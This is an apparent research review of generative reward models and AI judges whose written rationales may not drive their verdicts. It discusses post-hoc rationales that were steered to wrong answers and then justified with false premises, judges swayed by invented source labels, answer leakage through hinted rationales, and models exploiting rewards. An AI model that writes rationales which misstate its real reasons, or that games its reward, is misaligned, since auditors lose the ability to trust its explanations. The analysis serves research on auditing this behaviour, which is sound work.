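| Mathematics | 0.606 | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.685 |
| Science and code | 0.600 | 0.470 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Safety | 0.929 | 0.758 | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| Adversarial pairs | 0.807 | 0.702 | 0.866 | 0.887 |
| RM-Bench (%) | 75.7 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| PPE Correctness (%) | 65.8 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 72.1 |

LatentRM improves on the score-only model by 0.079 in mathematics and by only 0.013 in general chat, and it does worse in safety. The safety test has 480 pairs, so the two values of τ correspond to about 17 errors for the score-only model and 36 for LatentRM. LatentRM did not do worse on RM-Bench's safety questions, where it scored 95.1 per cent and the score-only model scored 94.8.

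The mix of training data does not fully explain why LatentRM neglects safety. Lee and colleagues suggest that it does so because general chat and mathematics make up 70 per cent of the data, but LatentRM improves on the adversarial dataset and on the science and code dataset, each of which is as small as the safety one.

The type of task may matter more. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared individual judgments by language models with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped when a judge had to verify something, as in mathematics and code, and was largely redundant when surface cues made the better response obvious. It sometimes made judgments worse by introducing irrelevant considerations. Reasoning can add little on a safety test where the score-only model already gets about 96 per cent right.

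LatentRM scored only 55.4 per cent on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, compared with 64.1 for the score-only model and 50 for guessing. A 60-character limit is an instruction of this general kind. Writing out a count could in principle help with such instructions, but this test showed no benefit.

In mathematics, much of LatentRM's gain over the score-only model may come from the base model's ability, before training on labels, to judge answers well when it wrote out its reasoning. On the MATH portion of PPE Correctness, the score-only model reached 76.1 per cent and LatentRM reached 92.7. The generative judge had already reached 89.0 before any reinforcement learning, using only its own written scores, and LatentRM's training improved on that figure.

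The evidence that the shared objective beats separate rewards is weaker. LatentRM leads the multitask baseline by 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness, but with only one run of each, it is unknown how much another seed would change those figures. Still, the lead is fairly consistent, since LatentRM is ahead on four of the five in-distribution tests.

Lee and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning for 100 steps. Another model, Qwen3.7-plus, compared responses to 200 prompts from each of the five datasets, with a correction for response length. The model trained with LatentRM won 56.9 per cent of comparisons against the untrained model, 58.5 per cent against the one trained with the score-only model, 52.0 per cent against the one trained with the multitask baseline and 51.5 per cent against the one trained with the generative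 judge. With about 1,000 prompts, the standard error is roughly 1.6 points, so the last two results are hard to distinguish from a tie. LatentRM's scores therefore look useful for training, though a scorer that ignored the rationale could also produce useful scores.

These results may not hold for larger models. *Multi-Crit* (2025) compared judges of images and text with and without reasoning and found that reasoning helped smaller models more, while models of about 30 billion parameters gained little. LatentRM is small by comparison, with 4 billion parameters.

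### The missing control

The score-only model uses no rationale and takes one response at a time, whereas LatentRM takes all the responses together. For the outside benchmarks, Lee and colleagues merged each prompt's pairs into one list for LatentRM but still gave the score-only model each response separately. LatentRM's lead of 7.1 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on PPE Correctness therefore doesn't separate the effect of the rationale from the effect of comparing responses.

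Seeing the whole list of responses could help a great deal even without a rationale. If several responses to a mathematics problem reach the same answer and the others all differ, the agreement is a clue to which answer is right, but a model that reads one response at a time cannot use it. *RewardAnything* (2025) argues that scoring responses separately overlooks their relative differences and leads to a shallow grasp of preferences.

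The LatentRM results lack one control, a scorer trained on the same labels that sees all the responses but no rationale. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly this comparison for reward models that judge responses about images and video without writing a rationale. With one base model, scoring all the responses together rather than separately raised average accuracy from 54.0 to 64.8 per cent. With another, it raised the average from 63.0 to 65.1 per cent, but separate scoring did better on three of the six benchmarks. The training loss also differed between the two versions, so seeing the responses together may not explain the whole gain. The larger gain exceeds LatentRM's lead over its score-only model, while the smaller gain is less than a third of LatentRM's lead on RM-Bench. Without the control, there is no good way to tell how much of LatentRM's lead comes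 from the rationale.

*Judging in Latent Space* includes a control of this kind for text. It compares a judge trained to write an evaluation before its verdict with one trained to give the verdict immediately. Both saw the two responses and a list of criteria. With one vote per pair, the judge that wrote no evaluation did better on three of four tests, by up to 7.3 points. Writing an evaluation helped on the difficult chat comparisons, raising accuracy from 67.2 to 69.8 per cent. Those judges learned to imitate existing evaluations, so the result may not carry over to a writer that learns from the scorer's likelihood. It does show that a judge that sees both responses can be a strong competitor without a rationale.

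Such controls can also show when reasoning is unnecessary. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained language models with rewards for correct answers, then repeated the training without written reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low on both causal importance and verifiability, final accuracy with and without reasoning differed by only about 5 points on average.

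Some reward models almost have the control built in. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a model that gives a preference in its first token and writes reasoning only if its confidence is too low. Running it in both modes on every pair would show where the reasoning changes the verdict, although training the reasoning mode also changes the model.

### Does LatentRM's scorer use the text?

Comparing LatentRM with the multitask baseline avoids the problem of separate scoring, because both are given the full list and train their scorers on the same loss. If both scorers ignored the rationale, the two systems should differ only by chance. In mathematics, LatentRM's average log-likelihood on the test set was −0.840 and the baseline's was −0.901. In safety, the baseline's was higher, at −0.142 compared with −0.199 for LatentRM. The most natural explanation is that the two writers produce different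 text and the scorers respond to it. Each system was run only once, so this is modest evidence that the scorers rely on the rationales. It does not show whether they respond to the reasons, the wording or a verdict stated in the evaluation.

Lee and colleagues offer more direct evidence in an analysis of score gaps. For each test example, they took the responses labelled best and worst, and plotted the gap between the writer's two written scores against the gap between the scorer's two scores. When the written scores ranked the pair in the wrong order, LatentRM's scorer often ranked it correctly, much more often than the multitask baseline's scorer did. Lee and colleagues conclude that LatentRM does not simply repeat the written scores and that it uses the reasoning as supporting evidence.

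The paper supports its conclusion about repetition well, but not its conclusion about reasoning. Suppose the writer's rationale mentions that Response B is 71 characters long but still gives B 7.4 and A 6.9, and the scorer then ranks A higher. The scorer may have used the remark about length, or it may have ignored the rationale and scored the two advertisements directly. The plot would look the same in either case.

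Another weakness of the comparison with the baseline is that the two writers probably make different mistakes. LatentRM's writer isn't rewarded for correct written scores, so it may get easy pairs wrong, and a scorer could correct those without much help. The baseline's writer is trained on those scores, so its remaining mistakes may be mostly on hard or mislabelled pairs. LatentRM's scorer could then recover more often without making any more use of the text. Comparing the two systems only on pairs where both have wrong written scores would reduce this problem.

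The recoveries should also worry an auditor, because anyone who reads 7.4 for B and 6.9 for A will conclude that the model prefers B, when its actual score favours A. If the evaluation's reasons support A, they conflict with the numbers in the rationale. If they support B, the actual score conflicts with the stated reasons, and the rationale is not causally faithful. The published analysis does not sort the recovered cases this way, though doing so would take only some reading.

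An intervention could test whether the scorer uses the reasoning or bypasses it. The tester would keep the advertisements and written scores fixed and replace the evaluation with one, sampled for the same input, that reaches the opposite conclusion. The scorer's preference should weaken or reverse if it uses the evaluation, whereas its scores should barely change if it judges the advertisements directly. Lee and colleagues report no such test, and their only appendix contains the full prompt template.

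No independent replication of LatentRM seems to have appeared yet, but *Judging in Latent Space* ran a similar intervention on its own judge, whose intermediate steps are vectors instead of words. For 398 pairs of responses, it changed one judging criterion to favour a chosen response, then restored the original criterion and replayed the intermediate steps the judge had produced under the changed one. The log-odds of the chosen response rose by 2.75, compared with 4.58 when the changed criterion was also left in place. Replaying steps produced under a paraphrase of the criterion had a much smaller effect. That judge's verdict therefore relies on its intermediate steps, though a person cannot read reasons directly from vectors. The same replay would test whether LatentRM relies on its rationales, which are text an auditor can read, and would require no retraining.

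## Rationales written after the verdict is settled

The writer in a reward model processes the prompt and every response before it produces the first word of a rationale, so its internal state may already favour one response. With the two bicycle advertisements, the exclamation mark in Response B might tip that state towards A, and the writer might then produce a sensible paragraph about the character limit instead. A rationale is verdict-first when it only supports a verdict reached before it was written.

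### How an early verdict shapes the text

The writer's state just before the first word implies a verdict, $v(x)$. The writer then samples its text from $p(z \mid x, v(x))$, so in the causal graph, $x$ affects $z$ partly through $v$. In a verdict-first writer, changing $v$ while the advertisements stay the same would change which response the text favours, and the text would hardly ever end up favouring a response that $v$ did not. A writer that starts with a weak leaning and often abandons it after counting the characters is not verdict-first.

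Training on verdicts does little to discourage a model from settling on a verdict before writing its rationale. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that a reward for the outcome arrives only at the last step, which makes it hard to assign credit to earlier steps. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, every token of a sampled text shares one advantage. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometry example in which two solutions receive the same reward for the correct answer, 20. One derives it step by step, while the other reaches 11 by faulty reasoning and then declares that the answer should be 20.

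If a rationale states its verdict first and that verdict matches the label, the update likewise reinforces every word that follows, although none of those words helped produce the verdict.

Suppose the early verdict matches the label in 70 pairs out of 100. Careful checking would overturn it in 10 pairs, rightly in 8 and wrongly in 2, which would raise the number of matches to 76. In the other 90 pairs, checking the early verdict and defending it get the same reward, so a reward for correct verdicts can favour checking only through those 10. This incentive also shrinks during training, because the labels improve the early verdict too and leave fewer mistakes for checking to correct.

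### Order on the page and order in the computation

Some language model judges write the verdict first and the explanation after it. Since a language model writes from left to right, the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. A rationale that comes first can influence the verdict, but the verdict may already be settled before the model starts writing.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a judge whose output format puts a reasoning field before the verdict field. It concludes that the judge had already committed to a verdict in its prose by the time it reached the verdict field, and that the verdict token only copied it. The token's probability therefore doesn't show when the judge settled on the verdict, and an auditor has to look for the commitment earlier, in the prose or before it.

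Developers can ask a judge to give evidence before it states a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, have a judge write notes on each criterion with quoted passages, lock the notes against editing, and only then score and rank the responses. They report that this made judgments less sensitive to irrelevant labels. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the judge is forbidden to name a winner while it gathers evidence and a later call sees only that evidence. This made the judging worse, but the later call could not see the original responses, so the result does not show that gathering evidence first is harmful in itself. In either version, an instruction not to state a preference controls what the judge writes, but the judge's internal state may favour one response while it chooses what to quote.

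In a judge that writes its verdict as text, an early verdict can determine both the reasons and the outcome. In LatentRM, the writer's early verdict shapes the rationale, but a separate scorer may still base its score on the reasons given there. If it does, the rationale is causally faithful, whatever led the writer to favour A over B. The scorer would still be working from selected evidence, because a writer arguing for A is unlikely to mention A's faults.

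### Reading or forcing the verdict early

Researchers have looked for early verdicts by reading or editing a model's activations (the numbers its layers pass forward) and by making the model answer before it can reason. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) copied activations from a run on an altered input into an ordinary run and recorded the earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the verdict. Across 41 judges, the median position of that layer was 58 per cent of the way through the network, whereas the verdict became readable from the activations only at about 91 per cent.

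Those depths are layers at the position where the judge gives its verdict, not points in a written rationale, so the experiment doesn't show that verdicts come before reasons. It does show that a verdict may have formed even when an auditor fails to read one from the activations.

In the same study, the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time on a benchmark where the superficially better response is the worse one. A probe, a small classifier trained on the same judges' activations, reached 84.6 per cent, and still reached 68.6 per cent after a correction for length, position and other surface features. The activations thus contained information about the label that the verdicts did not reflect. A probe that predicts the human label from the writer's state is therefore poor evidence of an early verdict. To provide better evidence, the probe has to predict the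 model's eventual verdict, including on pairs the model judges wrongly.

A simpler method is to take the verdict directly from the probabilities of the permitted answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared verdicts obtained this way with verdicts that judges wrote out, and the two agreed on 96.96 per cent of judgments. This is evidence about rationales only if the judges wrote their reasons before their verdicts. If they wrote only a verdict, the two methods should agree almost automatically.

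Comparisons that remove the reasons are more informative. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges explain themselves before the verdict, then give only the verdict. Without the explanations, their judgments generally became less consistent. On hard comparisons, Qwen3-30B degraded by 52 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Written reasons seem to have helped the weaker judge but not the stronger one. In *IRPM* (2026), which trains a generative reward model to score responses one at a time, dropping the critique lowered average performance on two benchmarks by 2.4 per cent.

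Many verdicts can change even when average accuracy drops only slightly. Two judges that are each right on 80 per cent of pairs could disagree on as many as 40 per cent, if they never erred on the same pair. An auditor therefore needs to compare the verdicts pair by pair.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for models that forecast events. When the researchers supplied an empty reasoning section and forced an immediate answer, that answer matched the model's usual one on 67 per cent of questions. Reasoning mostly raised the probability of a candidate that already led, which the researchers take as a sign that the choice is largely made before the reasoning begins. A third of the answers differed, so the reasoning was not always an afterthought.

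*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) comes closest to changing $v$ while holding $x$ fixed. Its probes predicted a model's final answer from activations recorded before any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction the probes found made the model change its answer. When the push led to a wrong answer, the written reasoning adapted to it, sometimes with false premises, sometimes with a conclusion that did not follow from its premises, and often with both. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), other studies from the same year also find that trained probes can detect a decision before the reasoning begins, while methods that need no training mostly fail.

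None of those models was a judge, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on a reward model trained from labels. Researchers would record which of the two advertisements the writer prefers when forced to choose before writing its rationale, then count how often the rationale favours the other one. They could then push the early preference towards B and see whether the writer starts to find faults in A.

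### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

The best evidence on how training for verdicts changes a judge's written reasons comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The paper introduced a measure called rationale consistency, which compares a model's reasons with those of human annotators.

They first took 250 examples from each of four areas (general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks) of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences. GPT-5 then split the explanations into lists of separate, concrete points. The lists leave out vague remarks such as "the response is helpful" and contain three to seven points each, with an average of 4.37.

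The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and scores each human point from 0, for absent or contradicted, to 1, for fully matched. Each of the model's reasons may match only one human point, so a broad claim like "A follows the instructions better" cannot earn credit several times. If $S_k$ is the total score of the best such matching for example $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of human points, then over $N$ examples

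$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

One test case resembles the bicycle example. The prompt asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters, and the experts preferred Response B. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The reasons o3-mini gave included B's emoji and its heading, which describes the advertisements as under 100 characters, but matched none of the four human points. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the four, and included that at least two of A's advertisements ran to 110–120 characters and that A never named the product.

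The same contrast appeared across the whole test. The 19 models agreed with the human verdicts roughly 76 to 82 per cent of the time, with o3 and o3-mini close together. But o3-mini's rationale consistency was 0.205, almost 50 per cent lower than o3's. GPT-5 scored 0.359, and the best models reached only about 0.4. Replacing the model that did the matching barely changed the scores. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later, which their experiments do not test for.

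They then trained judges from two Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters. One version received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. The other also received a reward for its reasons. The table shows the results, including those on a second set of 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators. JudgeBench contains pairs that require knowledge and reasoning.

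| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| One-sided praise (% of reasons) | 17.76 | 61.97 | 0.05 |
| JudgeBench, 14B model (%) | – | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30B model (%) | – | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench, 14B model (%) | – | 83.6 | 86.7 |
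| RM-Bench, 30B model (%) | – | 84.9 | 87.1 |

Training on verdicts alone more than tripled the share of one-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it to the other, as in "A is punchy and clear". Uncheckable claims and reasons about style also became more common, while references to specific evidence became rarer. These changes occurred even though the training prompt required the reasons before the verdict.

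During training, the verdict rewards were nearly identical for the two versions, so a developer who watched only those rewards would have missed the decline in the quality of the rationales.

### Paying for human reasons as well

The remedy multiplies two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The reward for reasons is average precision, which gives more credit when matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose the human list for the bicycle advertisements has two points and the model gives three reasons. If the model's first and third reasons match, the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/2$, or 0.83. If the unmatched reason comes first, the reward falls to $(1/2 + 2/3)/2$, or 0.58. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong or no reasons match.

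The improvement carried over when Wang and colleagues used the 30B judges to train another language model. The model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.08 per cent on creative writing, compared with 62.00 per cent for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.22 and 19.10, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Both factors were necessary. With a reward for reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Adding the two rewards did not solve the problem. In the conference version of the study, Wang and colleagues report that verdict and reasons were inconsistent in 16.5 per cent of cases when the rewards were added and 0.9 per cent when they were multiplied.

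The contradictions show that good reasons in the text do not automatically determine the verdict that follows. The reasons came first and closely resembled human ones, yet the model still gave verdicts they did not support. The remedy also requires human explanations, which ordinary preference datasets lack because they contain only labels.

### Matching human reasons is not the same as using them

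Wang and colleagues suggest that one-sided praise rose because the model often picks the winner first and then praises it. This is plausible, but a model that compared both advertisements carefully and then reported only the winner's merits would produce the same text. The verdict reward does not discourage such a summary. The figures show that the written comparison got worse, but not when the model reached its verdict.

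The drop in one-sided praise from 61.97 to 0.05 per cent may also owe as much to the format of the human lists as to more careful comparison. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors when it split up the experts' explanations, so a reward for matching those points favours reasons that identify faults over reasons that praise.

Higher rationale consistency does not show that the verdict depends on the reasons either. The combined reward requires a correct verdict and matching reasons, but contains no term for a connection between them. A model could earn this reward by choosing A before generating any reasons, then producing the criticisms experts usually make of a losing advertisement. Choosing early would even make it easier to match the experts' reasons, because once A is chosen, the most likely human points are faults in B, and the model can leave out A's faults.

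The combined reward raised consistency over the untrained model by 0.1213 on HelpSteer3, the source of the training reasons, but by only 0.0141 on creative writing, where the annotators were different. Part of the larger gain probably came from the model learning which points HelpSteer3's annotators tend to raise.

The 9.1-point gain on JudgeBench is the strongest evidence that the judge learned more than recitation, since attaching better reasons to settled verdicts should not have made it so much more accurate. Yet the extra supervision could have improved the verdicts in two ways. The judge may now work out the answer in its written reasons, or training on expert explanations may have taught it what good responses look like, which improved the verdicts it reaches before writing. Forcing both judges to answer without reasons would help to distinguish these explanations. If most of the gain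 remained, it would be due to the second. Deleting reasoning steps and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test of whether the verdict depends on the written reasons, though *CRoS* (2026) finds that models can exploit rewards built on such tests.

### What carries over to likelihood training

The Qwen judges learned from a reward for correct verdicts, whereas LatentRM learns from the log-probability of a label. The two objectives are closely related. Let $q$ be the probability that a judge ends with the observed verdict, averaged over the rationales it might write. Its average verdict reward is $q$, and the marginal objective is $\log q$. The gradients are linked by

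$$\nabla \log q = \frac{1}{q}\,\nabla q$$

For a single labelled pair, both objectives therefore push the model in the same direction, but they weight pairs differently. The logarithm gives a pair with $q = 0.3$ three times the weight of a pair with $q = 0.9$, while the plain reward weights them equally. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which gives the pair at 0.9 about 1.5 times the weight of the pair at 0.3.

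Likelihood training thus puts more weight on pairs the model gets wrong, where checking is more likely to change the verdict. This may slow the decline in the rationales. However, some of those pairs are mislabelled, and for them the extra weight would reward the rationale writer for arguing for the wrong response.

Maximising the score likelihood, or its Jensen bound, gives equal credit to good and bad reasons that predict the label equally well, so the rationales can drift towards whatever is easiest to write.

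The size of the effect does not carry over to LatentRM. Early in training, LatentRM's scorer may favour specific evidence over empty praise because it can check the evidence against the responses. But the scorer can also easily infer from praise which response the writer favours. The share of one-sided praise may therefore not reach 61.97 per cent, but it may not stay low either. Measuring this share before and after training would be easy and would show how much it changes.

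### When an early verdict does no harm

A rationale written after the verdict is settled can still give the real reason for it. Suppose Response B advertised a bakery instead of a bicycle workshop. The writer could recognise the mistake within a single pass, favour A before writing a word, and then write, "Response B advertises the wrong business." That mistake settled the verdict, so the rationale would not mislead a reader, and longer deliberation would add nothing.

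This reply is sound for easy pairs if the stated reason actually settled the verdict. An auditor can check this by editing the responses. If correcting the business in Response B removes the early preference for A, but deleting an exclamation mark does not, the stated reason is probably the real one. For the original pair, the auditor would shorten B to fit the limit while keeping its tone.

Experiments with irrelevant labels show how often easy judgments might fail such a check. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented origins and dates to responses without changing their text, then had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash judge 100 pairs from each of two datasets. Both judges favoured responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950, and responses attributed to experts or other people over those attributed to a language model. *The Silent Judge* treats a label's effect on the verdict as a sign of unfaithful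 reasoning when the rationale never mentions the label.

Tapwal and colleagues add a measure for cases where the verdict stays the same. They show a judge two summaries of a document, with and without false labels for their source, and calculate how much its explanation changes. If the reasons change with the label but the verdict does not, at least some of those reasons probably did not determine the verdict. The measure needs a comparison with repeated runs under identical conditions, because a judge that samples its text will vary its explanations anyway. Their formal definition of faithfulness requires that, once the texts are known, knowing the explanation does not change the probability of a ranking. This definition is less useful here, because a judge that ignores its explanation entirely also satisfies it.

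The reply fails on pairs that a single pass cannot resolve. If two responses offer long proofs and one contains an error in its ninth step, an early verdict is close to a guess, based perhaps on length or confident wording. The verdict then doesn't depend on the error, and the model may write a rationale for its guess without checking the proofs for errors. Developers also have the most reason to want a written rationale for these pairs.

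## Rationales that leak the answer

A rationale can predict the label by containing it. For the two bicycle advertisements, the text "Response A is better" gives no reason, but it is enough for the scorer to match the annotator. This answer leakage can arise in two ways. A developer may give the writer the label during training and ask for a rationale that fits. The writer may also generate its own verdict without being given the label, and the scorer then copies that verdict.

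### What a hint costs under the full bound

There is a good argument for showing the writer the label. On a difficult input, most of the rationales a writer samples lead to the wrong verdict, whereas a writer that knows the answer can look for reasons that support it. Variational inference, a standard way of training models with unobserved variables, allows this but attaches a charge. Let $q(z \mid x, y)$ be a hinted writer, one that sees the label, and let $p(z \mid x)$ be the unhinted writer that developers will deploy. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) then holds for any hinted writer:

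$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x, y)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The first term measures how well the scorer predicts the label from hinted rationales. The second term is a penalty that grows when the hinted writer produces text that the unhinted writer would rarely produce. If the two writers are the same, the penalty is zero and the ELBO becomes the Jensen bound.

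A hinted rationale can contain information about the label that the input lacks. The conditional mutual information measures how much:

$$I(Y; Z \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

This quantity is zero for an unhinted writer. For a hinted writer, it is an upper bound on the average gain from leakage and a lower bound on the average penalty, with both averages taken over the data.

1. The scorer's average log-probability cannot exceed $-H(Y \mid X, Z)$, which equals $-H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; Z \mid X)$. Leaked information therefore lifts the first term above the ceiling of a score-only model by at most $I(Y; Z \mid X)$.
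2. Write $\bar q(z \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, q(z \mid x, y)$ for the mixture of texts that the hinted writer produces for $x$ across all the raters' labels. The average charge equals $I(Y; Z \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$. The added divergence is never negative, so the charge is at least $I(Y; Z \mid X)$.
3. Subtracting the charge from the first term leaves at most $-H(Y \mid X)$, the same ceiling as before.

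Suppose raters split evenly over a pair of advertisements, so that a score-only model can reach at best −0.693 nats. The hinted writer writes "A" when the label is A and "B" when it is B, and the scorer copies the letter. This raises the first term from −0.693 to 0. The unhinted writer does best by writing each letter half the time, so the penalty for every hinted rationale is log 2, or 0.693. The total is therefore −0.693, the same as the score-only model's best. If the unhinted writer wrote "A" 90 per cent of the time, the average penalty would be 1.204 and the total would be lower than the score-only model's best.

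The full bound, which is the ELBO with a hinted writer, gives the leaking system the same value as the best honest one, so it neither rewards nor discourages leakage. In this leaking system, the deployed writer picks a score at random and states it in the rationale, and the scorer outputs that score. The Jensen bound assigns the same system a value of minus infinity.

The protection also depends on applying the full penalty. If a developer multiplies the penalty by 0.1, the leaking system's total becomes −0.069 nats, which is 0.624 nats above the honest ceiling. With no penalty, the total is 0.693 nats above the ceiling.

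### How training drops the charge

A common pipeline puts the answer in a model's prompt, asks for a rationale, keeps the rationales that lead to the right label and trains a second model to imitate them without seeing the answer. Imitation reduces the divergence by moving the second model towards the first, but nothing moves the first model away from leaking the answer. The divergence cannot fall below $I(Y; Z \mid X)$, and the pipeline does not use this remainder to select rationales.

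The best possible imitator is the mixture $\bar q(z \mid x)$, since it makes the added divergence in step 2 zero. Sampling from it is equivalent to drawing a verdict in proportion to the raters' shares, then writing what the hinted writer would have written for that verdict. If raters split 80/20 between A and B over the bicycle advertisements, the imitator's rationales argue for A and B in the same proportions. The imitator need not follow this procedure internally to produce the same text. If the hinted rationales weigh both responses before favouring one, the imitator can also delay choosing a verdict. If they favour the labelled winner from the first sentence, the imitator has to guess the winner by then, so its rationale is verdict-first.

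Likelihood training has used hinted rationales from early on. TRICE, a 2023 method by Phan and colleagues, keeps one rationale in memory for each question. For a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they filled this memory by giving the model the question and the correct answer, then asking it to think step by step. For grade-school mathematics problems, they left the answer out of the starting prompt.

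In TRICE, the hint mainly affects the start of training. Each time the model revisits a question, it writes a new rationale without the hint, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the correct answer. On average, a hinted rationale is replaced after a number of visits equal to one divided by the model's chance of success. That is about two visits if the model answers correctly half the time, and about 20 if it does so 5 per cent of the time. Hinted text therefore lasts longest on the hardest questions, where a reader would most want to know whether the reasoning is sound. Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning.

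They also tried training the hinted writer itself with reweighted wake-sleep, but decided against it. Sometimes the rationales shrank to nothing. Careful tuning prevented this, but the hinted writer then imitated the unhinted one almost to the end and inserted the correct answer, whether or not it followed from the reasoning. In one run, the divergence between the two writers was about 0.61 nats up to the final answer and about 42.5 nats within it.

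A penalty of 42.5 nats should have stopped the rationales from copying in the answer. A probable reason it didn't is that reweighted wake-sleep weights each sampled rationale only against the others in its group. If every sample in the group copies in the answer, they all incur a similar penalty, so it cancels out.

### RationalRewards

The clearest case of this pipeline in a reward model is *RationalRewards*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (April 2026). Their model judges images created or edited to follow an instruction. They derive the ELBO with a hinted writer and match the ELBO's parts to three phases of training.

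1. **Generation.** A teacher model with 32 billion parameters receives the instruction, the images and a line that gives the human preference. It compares the images on up to four aspects, such as faithfulness to the instruction and visual quality. For each aspect it writes a justification, a score from 1 to 4 for each image, and the winner.
2. **Filtering.** The teacher reads the rationale again without the label and has to say which image is preferred. The rationale stays only if the answer matches the label. About 72 per cent survive, which leaves roughly 57,600 of 80,000 pairs.
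3. **Imitation.** A student with 8 billion parameters learns to write the surviving rationales without seeing the label.

According to the paper, filtering rationales raises the first term of the ELBO, and training the student to imitate them lowers the KL penalty. This is correct for the student. But the teacher is fixed, so the KL penalty never affects what it writes, and the filter selects on the first term alone. The rationales most certain to pass are therefore the ones that reveal the label most plainly.

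Users often need a score for a single image, so the teacher writes a second set of rationales, each about one image. It receives the surviving comparison as a reference, with instructions not to mention it and to act as if the judgment were its own. These rationales therefore leave out one of their sources by design, and that source was itself written to fit the label.

The comparison template puts each justification before the scores, but the printed templates for single images put each score before its justification, so the justification cannot have influenced the score. When developers use the model to train an image generator, the reward is the average of these single-image scores.

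The student predicts human preferences well. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of the untrained student, the teacher, and a student that imitated the same amount of the teacher's output without hints.

| Test | Untrained student | Imitation without hints | RationalRewards | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB2, generated images | 59.4 | 57.4 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| MMRB2, edited images | 61.7 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
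| EditReward-Bench | 51.9 | 56.8 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| GenAI-Bench, generated images | 55.1 | 59.3 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| GenAI-Bench, edited images | 50.1 | 62.8 | 80.1 | 76.3 |

Wang and colleagues attribute their student's advantage of up to 17.3 points over imitation without hints to their way of producing rationales. But the hints and the filter also brought human labels for the roughly 57,600 surviving pairs into the training text, and the comparison student was trained without those labels. The gap shows that the student learned from the labels, but not whether it did so through the justifications or through the lines that name the winner. Training a student on the winners alone would help separate the two, but the paper reports no such test.

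Using the critiques to rewrite requests provides better evidence that they have content. When the student criticised an edited image and revised the request to match, one image editor's score on ImgEdit-Bench rose from 3.52 to 4.01. Training the same editor with the student's scores reached only 3.84. A bare verdict could not have specified what to change. Some of the benefit may come from rewriting in general, though. On a test of physical realism, a tool that rewrote requests without seeing any output raised the editor's score from 41.07 to 45.28, and the critiques raised it to 48.12. The critiques evidently contain useful observations, but none of these experiments tests whether the scores depend on those observations.

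### Would the filter keep a bare verdict?

Suppose the teacher wrote only "Image A is better." When the filter prompts the teacher with this sentence and the question of which image is preferred, the teacher would answer "A" and the filter would keep the rationale, even though it gives no reason. It would pass because the paper counts a rationale as explanatory if it contains enough information to predict the preference, and a verdict alone does.

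The teacher is unlikely to write anything so short, because the template requires a justification for every aspect, but the filter adds no further safeguard. The filter also receives the entire rationale, including the scores and the named winners, so the teacher could answer by counting winners and ignoring every justification.

Wang and colleagues report that the filter rejected rationales that described things not in the images, argued for the image people liked less, or made only vague remarks about both. The filter helps remove rationales that favour the wrong image or neither, but it can miss an invented detail that favours the preferred image. Although the formula for the check includes the images, the printed prompt supplies only the instruction and the rationale. A reader without the images cannot tell that a sunset mentioned in the rationale is missing from them.

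The filter may also change which comparisons the student learns from. The teacher's rationales contradicted the label mostly when the two images were close in quality, so close comparisons are probably rarer after filtering. Some of the discarded labels were no doubt mistakes, but others may have recorded distinctions the teacher couldn't detect.

Developers could make the check stricter with little effort by removing the winners, the scores and the closing summary, then repeating it on the justifications alone. The share that still passed would be a first estimate of how many rationales support the label without simply stating it.

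### The case for and against hints

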